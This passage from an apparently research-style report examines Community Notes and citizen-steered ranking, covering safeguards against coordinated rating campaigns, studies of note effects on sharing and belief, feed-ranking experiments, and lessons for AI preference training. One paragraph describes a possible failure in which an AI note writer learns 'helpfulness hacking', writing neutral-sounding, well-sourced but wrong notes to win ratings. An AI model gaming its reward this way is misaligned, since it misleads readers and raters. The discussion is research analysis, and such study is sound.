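An attacker would then need enough accounts for X to select several of them by chance. If X asked 1% of contributors, the attacker would need about a hundred times as many accounts, raising the estimated cost per note from about $30 to about $3,000. The higher cost would deter a casual group more than a government or a well-funded campaign. The hundredfold figure comes from the cost model, not from an attack on the live system.

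X combines this filter with several older safeguards. The right-hand column shows which kind of manipulation each one mainly addresses, judging by Selvam and colleagues' descriptions.

| Safeguard | How it works | Main protection against |
|---|---|---|
| Correlated-rater detection | Looks for accounts with suspiciously similar ratings, then drops those ratings or recalculates scores without them | False publication and possibly removal |
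| Engagement check | Recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters and makes low-scoring notes wait for more ratings | False publication |
| Minimum support | Requires at least four "helpful" ratings from each side of the viewpoint scale | False publication |
| Complaint check | Raises the threshold from 0.40 to 0.50 when many raters report problems such as unreliable sources | False publication |
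| Population sample | Compares the full score with one based on requested ratings | False publication |
| Inertia | Sometimes lets a published note stay up until its score falls below 0.39 | Removal |

About 2% of the published notes in Laprevotte's data had fewer than three ratings from one side, so the minimum-support rule may not have applied to every model or period. The rule also does little against accounts that already pose as members of both camps. Detecting correlated raters is more promising, because a group that reuses the same accounts on many notes leaves a pattern. To avoid leaving one, the group would need more accounts or more varied behaviour.

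Most of these safeguards make it harder to publish a note, but the recorded campaigns mainly tried to keep notes from being published. The population sample, as described, only blocks notes whose support looks artificial and does not restore notes that were blocked by artificial-looking opposition. Inertia helps only a little, since an attack on the shared note in the example would need five hostile raters from the small camp instead of four. The complaint check could even help a group that wants a note removed, because false complaints also raise the threshold.

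X could also use requested ratings to protect notes from removal. If the people it had asked still found a note helpful, X could keep the note up while investigating a sudden wave of negative ratings. But random selection would not solve the problem in Truong and colleagues' simulation, because if a fifth of all contributors were hostile, about a fifth of any random sample would be hostile too.

Other defences would burden honest contributors. Stricter identity checks would exclude some of them, and tests to block automated rating would slow everyone down. A higher threshold for publication would let fewer bad notes through but hold back more good ones. Selvam and colleagues also considered describing viewpoints with more than one number, which would make false agreement harder to construct. They worry that the model might then treat differences in tone or humour as political divides. Andreou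 and Sirivianos found evidence for a second axis, which suggests that at least one additional number would capture something more substantial than tone or humour.

### Open data for auditors and attackers

X says it publishes the Community Notes code and data so that anyone can audit them. Attackers can use the same material to reconstruct the model, estimate where accounts and notes stand, and rehearse an attack without touching the live platform. Selvam and colleagues found that such preparation took negligible resources and that X could not make it meaningfully harder without giving up some transparency. The 48-hour delay keeps attackers from following a new note's scores in real time, but they can still learn how the system works from old ratings.

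Outsiders have also learned most of what they know about the system's faults because it is open. The simulations used X's code, and the Stanford collaboration led to a new defence. *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025), submitted to Meta's Oversight Board in December, reports that its analysis of X's programme would have been impossible without the public data. It also credits public criticism of slow notes with prompting the scoring change that X began testing in November 2025.

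Meta keeps its programme's ratings and unsuccessful notes secret, so outsiders cannot check whether a small group of accounts has consistently rated down notes on one party's posts, or how many notes disappeared as a result. Meta could look for such a group itself, but the public would have to trust that it had done so and had treated all parties alike.

Keeping the data secret would make a precise attack harder but would not remove the weakness, because someone who follows politics can often guess which notes each side will like, and the appeals on Telegram required no data. Releasing the data after a longer delay or only to approved researchers would reduce the risk somewhat, but the second option would let the platform choose who may investigate it.

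Requested ratings could let X keep its rules public. If X selects contributors unpredictably, an attacker who has read all the code still can't decide which ones it will ask. Auditors would need to be able to verify the selection afterwards, because a company that secretly chose the raters could influence the verdict.

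## Measured effects on what people see, share and believe

A rating system that resists manipulation may still have little effect on readers. Most of the evidence on this concerns Community Notes, because X publishes the notes, the ratings and the time each note appeared. The evidence on feeds ranked by other people's votes comes mainly from one online experiment.

### Sharing after a note appears

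In *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)*, Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2026) collected repost counts for the first 36 hours of 237,180 English-language posts written between October 2022 and June 2024. Contributors had proposed notes on all of these posts, but X had displayed a note on only 36,082. The researchers matched posts that had a visible note with posts without one that were similar in topic, tone and the author's following. They gave each post without a note an imaginary display time, taken from its match.

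They then used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in one group with the change in another over the same period. Almost any post is shared less as it ages, so simply comparing reposts before and after a note appeared would overstate the note's effect. Subtracting the decline among the posts without notes corrects for this. On this measure, a visible note reduced reposts over the next twelve hours by 61.2%. The reduction was 36.3% in the first hour and 67.4% in the twelfth.

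Another team found a similar effect with a different method. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* uses synthetic controls, which are weighted mixtures of other posts used to estimate what would have happened to a post without its note. Between March and June 2023, notes reduced later reposts by 46.1% and likes by 44.1%. For the same four months, Chuai and colleagues had estimated that notes reduced reposts by between 45.6% and 55.2%. Their estimates grew over time, which they attribute partly to notes appearing faster.

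Views fell less than reposts and likes did. This fits the explanation Chuai and colleagues prefer, that people who see a note become less willing to share the post. They point out that X's published ranking code contains no penalty for noted posts. But a recommender that rewards engagement would probably still show a post to fewer people once readers stopped sharing it, so some of the effect may come from the ranking.

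The reduction was nearly identical among left-leaning (62.5%) and right-leaning (62.6%) reposters. It was larger among people who had never interacted with the author (68.2%) than among those who had (58.6%). Notes also had less effect on posts about politics or health and on posts from accounts with many followers. A note on a false election claim from a famous politician would therefore probably have less effect than average, even if raters agreed to publish it.

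The main weakness of both studies is that nobody assigned notes at random. A note appears when raters agree, which may happen just as journalists or people replying to the post are debunking the same claim. Chuai and colleagues found that the two groups of posts followed similar paths before the notes appeared, and a test with a placebo group showed no drop. These checks make other explanations less likely but cannot rule out the effect of an event that coincided with the note.

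### Why the roll-out had no visible effect

In *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* (2023), Chuai, Tian and colleagues tested whether the programme as a whole reduced engagement with misleading tweets, using data from July 2021 to April 2023. Only pilot participants could see notes until October 6, 2022, when they became visible to all users in the United States. Users everywhere could see them from December 11. The researchers found no evidence that misleading tweets received fewer retweets and likes after those dates. They also found no effect when they compared misleading tweets with and without a visible note.

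Several researchers have treated these results as conflicting. Truong and colleagues say the consensus that notes reduce engagement is weak. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) calls it curious that one team reported a 61% reduction and then, in "a more recent analysis", no effect. The analysis that found no effect was published later (the journal version came out in November 2024), but its data end in April 2023, fourteen months before the data in the study that found the reduction.

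The two studies also measure different outcomes. The 61.2% figure covers only reposts made after the note appeared, whereas the roll-out study used each tweet's total engagement, including any before a note was visible. A note's effect on that total depends on how much sharing is still to come when it appears.

| Share of a post's reposts still to come when the note appears | Reduction in the post's total reposts |
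|---|---|
| 90% | 55% |
| 50% | 31% |
| 25% | 15% |
| 10% | 6% |

(The table assumes that a note always prevents 61.2% of later reposts.)

Notes usually arrive late. Chuai and colleagues found that only 13.5% of published notes appeared before a typical noted post had received half of the reposts it gets in 36 hours. They estimate that notes reduced the total reposts of the average noted post by 14.9% (third row of the table). If every note had appeared two hours after the post, the reduction would have been 52.3%. Notes that appeared more than 24 hours after the post had no detectable effect on total reposts.

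The 14.9% figure counts every post equally, however widely people shared it. In absolute numbers, noted posts averaged 1,792 reposts, about 19% fewer than the predicted 2,222.

Chuai and colleagues call this the "system-wide effect", but it covers only posts that received a visible note. If notes prevented 430 reposts on each of the 36,082 noted posts, they prevented about 15.5 million in total. The whole dataset of posts with proposed notes had 431 million reposts, so notes would have reduced sharing across it by between 3% and 4%. This is a rough estimate, because some of the posts without a visible note were not misleading, and the dataset omits misleading posts that nobody wrote a note for. A before-and-after comparison could easily miss a change of that size, especially in the programme's first months, when notes had a smaller effect.

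When the programme expanded, contributors wrote more notes on verified accounts with many followers, which further complicated the roll-out study. After the worldwide launch, engagement fell for all fact-checked tweets, whether or not contributors had called them misleading. The fall disappeared when the researchers looked only at accounts that had received notes both before and after the launch.

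Both findings can therefore be correct. A visible note substantially reduces further sharing of its post, but the programme has had only a small effect on the total spread of misleading posts. Adding notes sooner and to more posts would reduce that spread more than making the notes more persuasive. If three-quarters of a post's reposts have already happened, even a note that stopped all further sharing would reduce the total by only a quarter.

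### What authors do after receiving a note

An author can respond to a note by deleting the post. X's data do not show when a post was deleted, so Chuai and colleagues compared posts whose notes scored just above the publication threshold of 0.40 with those whose notes scored just below it. The two groups should be much alike, except that readers could see the notes in the first group. The odds of deletion were 94.3% higher just above the threshold. For example, if the probability of deletion were 10% just below the threshold, it would be about 18% just above it.

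A separate study, described in the University of Rochester's *The most effective online fact-checkers?*, found that authors were 32% more likely to delete posts with public notes. The two estimates differ in size but are in the same direction.

An author may delete a post without becoming more careful afterwards. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (Chuai, Renault and colleagues, 2026) followed 19,854 accounts for four weeks before and after a note appeared on one of their posts. The comparison group was users whose posts had proposed notes that X never displayed. After a first note, the number of original posts changed by −0.1% relative to the comparison group (95% confidence interval −2.7% to +2.6%), so a large deterrent effect on posting is unlikely. The study also used a GPT model to identify misleading posts and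 found no detectable overall change in their number.

The effect varied between authors. The quarter of accounts whose earlier posts the model had rated most misleading wrote 10.2% more original posts after the note, and there was weaker evidence that the number of misleading ones rose by 8.3%. The increase was about 2.5 original posts a week when estimated with a second statistical method. Testing many subgroups often turns up a difference by chance, but this result held after a correction for testing fourteen characteristics.

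The cause is unclear. A public correction may provoke defiance. Chuai and colleagues cite a field experiment on X in which people told they had shared false political news then reposted lower-quality and more toxic material, although their original posts did not change in either respect. But accounts that post many misleading claims may receive notes during heated news events, when they would have posted more anyway. The measure of misleadingness is also rough, since it relies on a language model's assessment of four days of posts.

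*Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* cites another discouraging result, from Wirtschafter and Majumder, who found that users gained followers and engagement after their posts received a note. This may partly be because contributors are more likely to notice and write notes on posts by users who are already attracting attention.

### Trust in notes and judgments of posts

Supporters of Community Notes often argue that people trust their peers more than professional fact-checkers. Drolsbach, Solovev and Pröllochs (2024), in *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media*, tested this with 1,810 Americans, balanced between supporters of Joe Biden and of Donald Trump. Each participant saw 18 misleading and 18 accurate posts from X. One randomly chosen group saw only the posts. The other three groups also saw a fact-check on every misleading post: a short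 flag attributed to experts for one group, the same flag attributed to the community for another, and a real community note with its explanation for the third. Participants rated how misleading each post was and how much they trusted the fact-check.

| Result, on a scale from 0 to 100 | Expert flag | Community flag | Community note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust in the fact-check | 59 | 57 | 63 |
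| Increase in how misleading the misleading posts seemed | 7.1 | 6.0 | 9.6 |
| Decrease in how misleading the accurate posts seemed | 5.2 | 5.1 | 3.2 |
| Overall improvement in telling them apart | 6.1 | 5.5 | 6.4 |

Participants trusted community notes with explanations more than flags without them. Drolsbach and colleagues attribute most of the difference to the explanations. Peer authorship does not account for it, because participants trusted the community's flag slightly less than the experts' when neither included an explanation. The experiment had no group that saw explanations written by experts, so it cannot show whether people trust a community note more than a professional fact-check of the same length, and the result for the flags gives no reason to expect that they do.

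Biden supporters rated their trust in the notes at 68 on average and Trump supporters at 58, so a partisan gap remained. Participants who said they relied little on fact-checks, the people whose distrust the approach is supposed to overcome, did not trust the notes more than expert flags. In a follow-up with 675 participants, adding an explicit "misleading" label to the notes raised trust among Trump supporters by 2.5 points and lowered it among Biden supporters by 2.6.

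Notes were better than expert flags at convincing participants that misleading posts were misleading, but the overall improvement in participants' judgments was statistically indistinguishable between the two. This is because participants who had seen some posts with a flag or a note found the unlabelled ones more credible, which researchers call the implied truth effect. The effect improved their judgments because every unlabelled post in this experiment was accurate.

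On X, most misleading posts carry no note, so the same effect could do harm. Suppose that unlabelled misleading posts gained as much credibility as the accurate posts did in the experiment. With notes on a share c of misleading posts, the average change in how misleading such posts seem would be

9.6 × c − 3.2 × (1 − c)

Notes would have no net effect on the average credibility of misleading posts if they covered 25% of them. Below that, readers would on average find such posts more credible than if there were no notes. For expert flags, the break-even point would be about 42%. The real effect on posts without notes is probably weaker when labels are rare, since readers who seldom see a note have little reason to expect one. But no study of Community Notes described here measured this effect at realistic coverage, and it could offset much of the benefit.

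The sample also differed from X's users. Drolsbach and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, a website for paid research, and think people with more education were over-represented. Participants judged each post because the survey asked them to, whereas someone scrolling through a feed may not read the note. All the notes had passed X's test for agreement across viewpoints, so the experiment shows little about the effect of a bad note.

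### Feeds built from other people's votes

None of these studies changed the order of anyone's feed. Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen came closer to testing citizen steering in *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form* (2024), where one group's votes decided what another group saw. They preregistered their hypotheses and recruited 1,500 Americans in two waves.

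In the first wave, 500 people voted on 72 short posts, twelve on each of six topics. Three topics were matters of opinion, such as whether religion has been good for humanity. The other three were predictions that could later be checked, such as whether July 2023 would be the hottest July on record. Participants could upvote a post, downvote it or pass.

In the second wave, 1,000 new participants stated their belief on each topic on a scale from 0 to 100, read three posts and stated their belief again. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five ways of choosing the posts:

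- **Random** selection.
- **Total votes**, up or down, as a simple form of engagement ranking.
- **Own side's upvotes**, which gave liberals the posts that liberals liked most and conservatives the posts that conservatives liked most. This version imitates a personalised feed.
- **Bridging**, which picked the posts whose upvotes were most evenly balanced between liberals and conservatives.
- **Intelligence-based** ranking, which picked posts that the other side had voted up and the participant's own side had passed over, in the hope of exposing people to inconvenient facts.

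To compare two methods, the researchers repeatedly drew a group of 100 people from each and calculated how often one method's group did better. A figure of 50% means no difference.

| Compared with | Bridging gave more consensus | Intelligence-based ranking gave a more accurate group average | Intelligence-based ranking gave more accurate individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 35% | 67% | 80% |
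| Total votes | 38% | 17% | 25% |
| Own side's upvotes | 65% | 60% | 72% |
| Bridging | – | 57% | 59% |
| Intelligence-based | 33% | – | – |

The clearest result was that the personalised feed led, on average, to less consensus and less accurate beliefs than each of the alternatives, even though participants rated its posts the most insightful and upvoted them the most. Their approval of the posts was therefore a poor indicator of how the feed affected their beliefs.

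Bridging produced more consensus than the personalised feed but less than random selection. Burton and colleagues report "partial support" for their hypothesis, which their registered rule defined as bridging beating at least one of the four alternatives, by any margin above 51%. The intelligence-based ranking beat three alternatives on accuracy but lost heavily to ranking by total votes. The 2026 version of the paper describes the same overall pattern. The University of Copenhagen's announcement, *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs*, says that the intelligence-based ranking improved accuracy compared with random and engagement-based ranking. In the 2024 figures, the claim about engagement-based ranking holds for the personalised feed but not for ranking by total votes.

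The researchers' definition of bridging may explain part of the failure. They ranked posts by the balance of upvotes, not their number, so a post with five upvotes from each side would outrank one with 100 from liberals and 90 from conservatives. Community Notes requires substantial support as well as balance. Under the experiment's rule, a bland post that few people on either side cared about could rank highly, and there is no reason to expect such a post to bring people closer together.

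The experiment also used very few posts. Everyone in the bridging group saw the same three posts on each topic, so the consensus result depends on nine posts, and a single persuasive or irritating one could have changed it. Three predictions are also too few to show that a ranking method makes people more accurate in general, because posts that happened to push readers towards the right answer would produce the same result as a good method. Drawing 10,000 groups does not solve this, since they all came from the same 200 or so people in each condition. Burton and colleagues acknowledge that the results varied a great deal by topic.

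The researchers told participants to vote a post up if they agreed with it "and/or" thought more people should see it. Participants voted up 57% of the posts that matched their existing beliefs and 24% of those that did not. Tournesol asks users only what it should recommend more widely. A question that did not mention agreement might produce less partisan votes, but the experiment did not test this. It shows that modest changes in ranking can shift beliefs immediately after reading, but it did not test whether those shifts lasted.

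### Ranking by what users say they want

Ranking can also draw on each user's stated preferences. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) studied this using real feeds. In February 2023, they recruited 806 American Twitter users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown them and the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order, including whether they wanted to see more like them.

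The most recent tweets from the accounts a user follows give a baseline that reflects the user's own choices. Compared with this baseline, the engagement-based ranking selected tweets that expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how much tweets in the baseline typically vary). The selected tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24 standard deviations each. Readers felt worse about their opponents after reading them, by 0.17 standard deviations. Among political tweets, users did not prefer the ones the algorithm selected.

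The researchers then used each person's answers to build a third feed from the collected tweets that the person valued most. This feed contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than the engagement-based one. A potential side effect was that it showed people more tweets that agreed with their own politics. Ranking tweets by what users say they want could therefore make their feeds calmer but also reduce their contact with opposing views.

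Participants never used the third feed, which was hypothetical, so the study cannot show whether it would have changed their beliefs or kept them on Twitter. The effect on usage matters to a platform, because Twitter's own randomised experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the engagement-based ranking than with the most recent tweets. The participants were paid survey-takers who used Chrome, and the researchers had not registered predictions about the third feed, so their analysis of it was exploratory.

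The most important limitation for citizen steering is that each participant's answers shaped only their own hypothetical feed, with no scores from other people's votes. People in the 2025 experiment likewise chose values only for their own feeds. These studies are evidence against ranking by engagement alone, but they do not show that a crowd of contributors would choose better posts for a stranger.

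Together, the audit and the experiment by Burton and colleagues do point to a risk, because in both, selecting posts by what people or their political allies approve of tended to favour their own side's views. A collective system can counteract this by combining everyone's judgments, but only if people from different sides contribute and the aggregation rule gives each side enough weight. The bridging condition did not beat random selection, which suggests that the details of the rule matter as much as the principle.

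### Tournesol's effect on viewers

Tournesol's scores come from contributors and appear in a real ranking, so the project could in principle provide the missing evidence. But the tests in *Solidago* cover only the scores, not whether viewers who receive the recommendations watch different videos, learn more or change their minds.

No published trial appears to have tested how Tournesol's browser extension affects viewers, so its effect is unknown. Records of what existing users watch would not show the effect, because people who install the extension probably already want more educational videos and might have found them anyway. The results for Community Notes also offer little guidance, because correcting a false post works differently from recommending a good video.

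### What a decisive trial would need

A trial of citizen-steered ranking would have to assign people to feeds at random and use scores from real contributors. Milli and colleagues found that showing the most recent tweets gave people less angry and hostile material than the engagement-based ranking did, so almost any alternative might look good compared with the platform's usual feed. At least one group should therefore receive a feed that uses neither engagement nor citizens' scores. Two further groups could receive feeds based on the same citizens' votes, one using an ordinary average and the other a bridging rule, so that any difference between them would come from the aggregation rule and not from who voted.

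The feeds would also need hundreds of posts on many topics, so that no single post could decide the result. Burton and colleagues point out that members of a control group may see the favoured posts anyway if their contacts share them. Assigning whole clusters of connected accounts to the same feed would reduce this problem but would require more participants.

X could test the effect of publishing more Community Notes by showing ordinary readers a random selection of the notes that fall just short of the publication threshold, which those readers do not see in their feeds. This would also show whether a slightly lower threshold does more good than harm. Hiding accurate corrections from some readers at random would be harder to justify, particularly on health.

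The trial should record what people saw, what they shared and how much time they spent on the platform, since a feed that improves beliefs will achieve little if people abandon it. It should test beliefs both immediately and several weeks later, and include false claims that never received a note, to reveal any implied truth effect. It should also measure exposure to opposing views separately, because a feed could make people feel warmer towards their opponents merely by showing them less of what they say.

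Such a trial would need a large sample, because the likely effects are small. Researchers would need about 1,100 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.17 standard deviations between two groups, the size of the change in feelings that Milli and colleagues found. They would need about 12,600 to detect a difference of 0.05, and more if they assigned people in clusters. A large platform could easily run a trial of either size. Tournesol's extension has few users, so the association would do better to recruit people who have never used it and pay them to keep it installed. A random half would receive Tournesol's recommendations, and the others would receive a selection of equally popular videos.

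## What carries over to general AI systems

Some researchers work on recommenders mainly because they expect the lessons to apply to far more capable AI. In 2019, Vendrov and Nixon argued in *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area* that better recommenders would help align artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can. Recommenders already affect billions of people, nobody can fully write down what these systems should aim for, and powerful organisations constantly try to manipulate them. No laboratory can reproduce those conditions, and with so many users, a research team can quickly find out whether an idea works.

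Vendrov and Nixon list problems shared by recommender alignment and AGI alignment. Both need systems that resist manipulation, learn values from ordinary language, make good use of scarce human feedback and can explain themselves to users. Both also need a better understanding of how people judge and decide. They guessed that fully aligning recommenders would solve 1–10% of the AGI alignment problem, but Vendrov had "very low confidence that these numbers mean anything".

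Tournesol's founders hold a stronger version of this view. Hoang gave YouTube's recommender a high probability of reaching AGI within roughly ten years, which would make aligning it urgent for its own sake. So far, the most general AI systems have been language models, built by companies that set out to make general systems. Even if YouTube's recommender never becomes an AGI, Tournesol could still be useful to alignment researchers, because they need large sets of considered human judgments, including the errors and attacks in real data. *Short term AI alignment as a priority cause* gives a more immediate reason to start with recommenders: a better one could direct donors to effective charities and perhaps save thousands of lives.

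### How the argument has aged

Two of the advantages that Vendrov and Nixon saw in recommenders have shrunk. They hoped that work on recommenders would teach developers how to extract people's goals from ordinary language, but language models acquired much of that ability without it. Techniques now transfer mostly the other way, as when language models write Community Notes. Developers can also test methods directly on chatbots, which now have enough users.

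The point about hostile conditions has held up better. The five accounts that rated down notes on Conservative posts were a real case. Outsiders can also study several years of public ratings from Community Notes, while companies that train chatbots on people's choices rarely release comparable records.

Vendrov and Nixon thought the most serious objection to this work was that companies would align recommenders anyway once it became practical and profitable. Seven years later, engagement still makes up most of the ranking score on large platforms, so the work was less superfluous than that objection implied. But their prediction that early successes would attract a lot of money and talent has not clearly come true either.

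They also conceded that success could do harm. People who see a well-behaved recommender might trust more powerful systems that the same methods cannot control. A tool that can reduce anger in a feed can also increase it. A partly aligned system might suppress emotions that people have good reason to feel, such as anger at a government that failed to prepare for a hurricane.

### When a vote for an answer makes it less likely

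The mathematics of pairwise comparison carries over most directly. In preference training, developers train an AI model on people's choices between its outputs. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a separate reward model, usually based on the Bradley-Terry model, learns from those choices to score answers, and the chatbot then learns to produce answers that score well. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the chatbot directly on people's choices.

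When a Tournesol contributor moves the slider further towards a video, that video's score always rises. This is not guaranteed for chatbots, because Tournesol stores a separate number for each video, while a language model has to score answers it has never seen by what they have in common with others. Each comparison therefore changes the scores of many answers at once.

*Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models* (Fageot, Blanchard and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example of what can go wrong. In concrete terms, suppose a chatbot can give three answers to a question about sleep. Answer A contains one statistic, B contains two, and C contains an anecdote instead. The model assigns one value to each statistic and another to each anecdote, both starting at 0. A rater prefers A to B. The only difference available to the model is that A has fewer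 statistics, so training lowers the value of a statistic, say to −1.

| Answer | Score before | Score after | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (one statistic) | 0 | −1 | 33% | 24% |
| B (two statistics) | 0 | −2 | 33% | 9% |
| C (one anecdote) | 0 | 0 | 33% | 67% |

The rater chose A over B, but A became less likely. A and B were equally likely before, and A is now 2.7 times as likely as B. Both became less likely relative to C, which nobody had judged.

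Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues (2025) prove in *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment* that the gain over B follows a general rule. For a broad class of methods that includes DPO, adding a comparison with a very small weight never reduces the winner's lead over the loser, provided training has settled at a stable solution. They call this local pairwise monotonicity. Guaranteeing that the winner's own score rises requires a much stronger condition involving every possible answer to the prompt. They consider it highly unlikely that any language model trained on comparisons meets that condition.

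They also trained six Llama models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on a public set of comparisons and checked the scores after individual training steps. The preferred answer's score sometimes fell, and the rejected answer's sometimes rose. These were small models from 2024, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens in current chatbots.

The model's inference in the example was reasonable, since its only evidence was that the answer with fewer statistics had won. A comparison between A and C could correct it. Developers who keep generating new answers and asking people to compare them would probably catch the mistake before long. The problem is more serious in a public vote, because a participant who learns that sincere support can hurt an answer has a reason to vote tactically. Bareilles and colleagues raise the same concern about paid annotators.

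Tournesol could estimate scores for videos nobody has compared without ever penalising a video for winning a comparison. Fageot and colleagues prove that a model can do this if it sorts videos into separate groups, such as YouTube channels, and scores each video by adding a channel score to a score specific to that video. In tests on artificial data, models of this general kind were more accurate than the ordinary version, especially when comparisons were scarce. A chatbot's answers do not fall into neat groups like channels, so this solution does not transfer directly.

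### Training on community ratings

Preference training usually relies on a fairly small group of labellers. In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025) proposed using ratings from Community Notes contributors instead, a method they call reinforcement learning from community feedback. A reward model would predict how people with different viewpoints would rate a draft note. The bridging formula would then turn these predicted ratings into a helpfulness score, which would serve as the AI writer's reward. The writer would therefore learn to produce notes that people who usually disagree find helpful, rather than notes that appeal to the average labeller.

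Li and colleagues, several of whom work on Community Notes at X, also describe how this could fail. An AI writer might learn "helpfulness hacking", producing notes that sound neutral and well sourced but are wrong. This danger grows as models get better at assembling evidence for almost any claim. The writer might also settle into a bland style that offends nobody, so Li and colleagues suggest rewarding original notes. They also suggest having one AI attack a note and another defend it while a person judges the exchange, to help raters spot errors.

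X has since put a related idea into use. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, describe the company's Community Writer, which produced about half of the published notes in June 2026. It uses two AI models to write drafts. One is an ordinary version of Grok. The other, CN Grok, has had extra training on data about which notes people found helpful. Past ratings also guide nearly every other step:

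1. A model predicts which posts are likely to end up with a published note, and the Community Writer skips many of the others.
2. Each writing model produces up to three drafts, and another model trained on ratings picks the best.
3. Further filters reject drafts that raters would probably not find helpful.
4. After submission, a model watches the incoming ratings and deletes notes that seem likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings.

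The Community Writer uses raters' time efficiently. About 29% of the ratings on its notes went to notes that X published, compared with 17% for notes by X's top writers. But Miller and colleagues don't report separate results for the two Grok models, so their results don't show how much the training on community feedback contributed. The Community Writer sometimes submitted notes from both models on a random tenth of posts, which could provide a fair comparison. All six authors work on Community Notes at X. They measured whether raters approved of the notes, not whether the notes were accurate.

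In the first step, the prediction model let through only 17% of the largest pool of posts. This reduced coverage of the posts on which a human note succeeded from 73% to 56%. Many skipped posts had too few viewers to attract ratings, but a model that selects for predicted agreement between camps would also tend to skip subjects on which they never agree. Human contributors can still write notes on those posts. A chatbot trained towards the same goal might learn to avoid contested questions, and its user would have nobody else in the conversation to ask.

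Publication alone is also a poor training reward. In the field test in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, X published 13% of the AI notes and 18% of the human ones, even though raters tended to prefer the AI notes, which arrived later. Training the AI note writer only to get published would have taught it to submit notes sooner, and possibly to drop a style that people liked.

Feedback can also improve a note without changing the model. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes X's collaborative notes, in which an experienced contributor flags a post and an AI drafts a note. Other contributors rate the note and can suggest changes in their own words, and the AI may then revise it. Suggesting changes gives contributors more say over the wording than voting does, and they can see whether the AI used their suggestions. A note that raters have found helpful is harder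 to replace than an unhelpful one, unless it proves inaccurate.

Other researchers use the term "community feedback" much more loosely. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) trains a model to recognise promising research by treating citations as the community's judgment. Citations are plentiful and free to collect, but scientists do not cite a paper in order to vote for it, so as a signal citations are more like clicks and watch time than like Tournesol comparisons.

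### Asking the public to write the rules

People can help decide the rules a chatbot follows, rather than rate its individual outputs. Companies and researchers have tried several ways of doing this.

| Project | Participants | How it combined their views | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's public constitution, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | Participants proposed principles and voted on them | Anthropic trained a separate research model |
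| The "moral graph", funded by OpenAI | 500 Americans | Participants judged which values were wiser | A structure that developers could use in training |
| OpenAI's public input, 2025 | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Staff and AI models turned rankings into proposed rules | OpenAI adopted some changes to its rules |
| OpenAI's crowd-written criteria, 2026 | Mostly the same people | A formula weighted each criterion by its ratings | A public dataset for comparing models |
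| Google DeepMind's AI representatives, 2026 | 746 people | AI agents debated and another AI wrote the decision | No change to a model |

Anthropic trains its Claude models with a method called constitutional AI, in which the AI itself judges answers against a written list of principles, the constitution. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that this makes public debate easier, because people can read and dispute a list of principles but cannot easily inspect thousands of choices by paid workers.

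For the 2023 experiment, Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. They recruited a sample that was representative by age, gender, income and geography, according to *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026). Participants used Polis, the bridging-based consultation tool, to vote. The resulting constitution put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility than Anthropic's own. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that the model trained on it showed less social bias than one trained on the standard principles, and *Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes its overall performance as equal or better. Because the experiment compared whole constitutions, it cannot show which of the public's principles caused these results.

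OpenAI has a comparable document, the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* reports that OpenAI had run pilot studies with around 1,000 people by February 2025. In the larger exercise described in OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), each person saw between 5 and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each and explained the ranking. OpenAI did not ask participants to read the Spec. An AI model then ranked the same answers according to the Spec, and participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time.

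That figure may overstate how closely the Spec matches people's views. The AI judge had previously been trained on human preference data, which may explain part of its agreement with people. OpenAI acknowledges this influence. The company also chose the prompts. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

OpenAI tried two methods of turning the disagreements into new rules. In one, an AI model proposed changes and kept those that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes by hand. The researcher inferred, as the automated method had not, that participants would want the chatbot to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent. But the manual method would not work for millions of responses. Neither method included asking participants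 whether the final proposals reflected what they meant.

The follow-up, described in *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), addressed part of this problem by asking people for their reasons. Participants rated criteria for a good answer from −10 to 10 and could add their own. For a prompt about whether a universal basic income would help the American economy, they wanted the answer to cite real trials and cover both sides without hinting that poor people are lazy. After cleaning, the dataset contained about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts.

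An answer earns points for each criterion that it meets:

points = average rating × (number of raters)^(1/4)

The software adds up the points and divides by the highest achievable total. The fourth root gives widely rated criteria only a modest advantage. If 16 people give a criterion an average of 5, it is worth 5 × 2 = 10 points. A criterion is worth the same if one participant wrote it and rated it at 10, and nobody else had the chance to rate it. The average also hides conflict. If eight people rate a criterion at 10 and eight at −10, it is worth nothing, just like a criterion that everyone considers irrelevant. Tournesol is designed to limit one person's effect on a score, but this formula has no comparable safeguard and would need one before anyone used it in an open vote.

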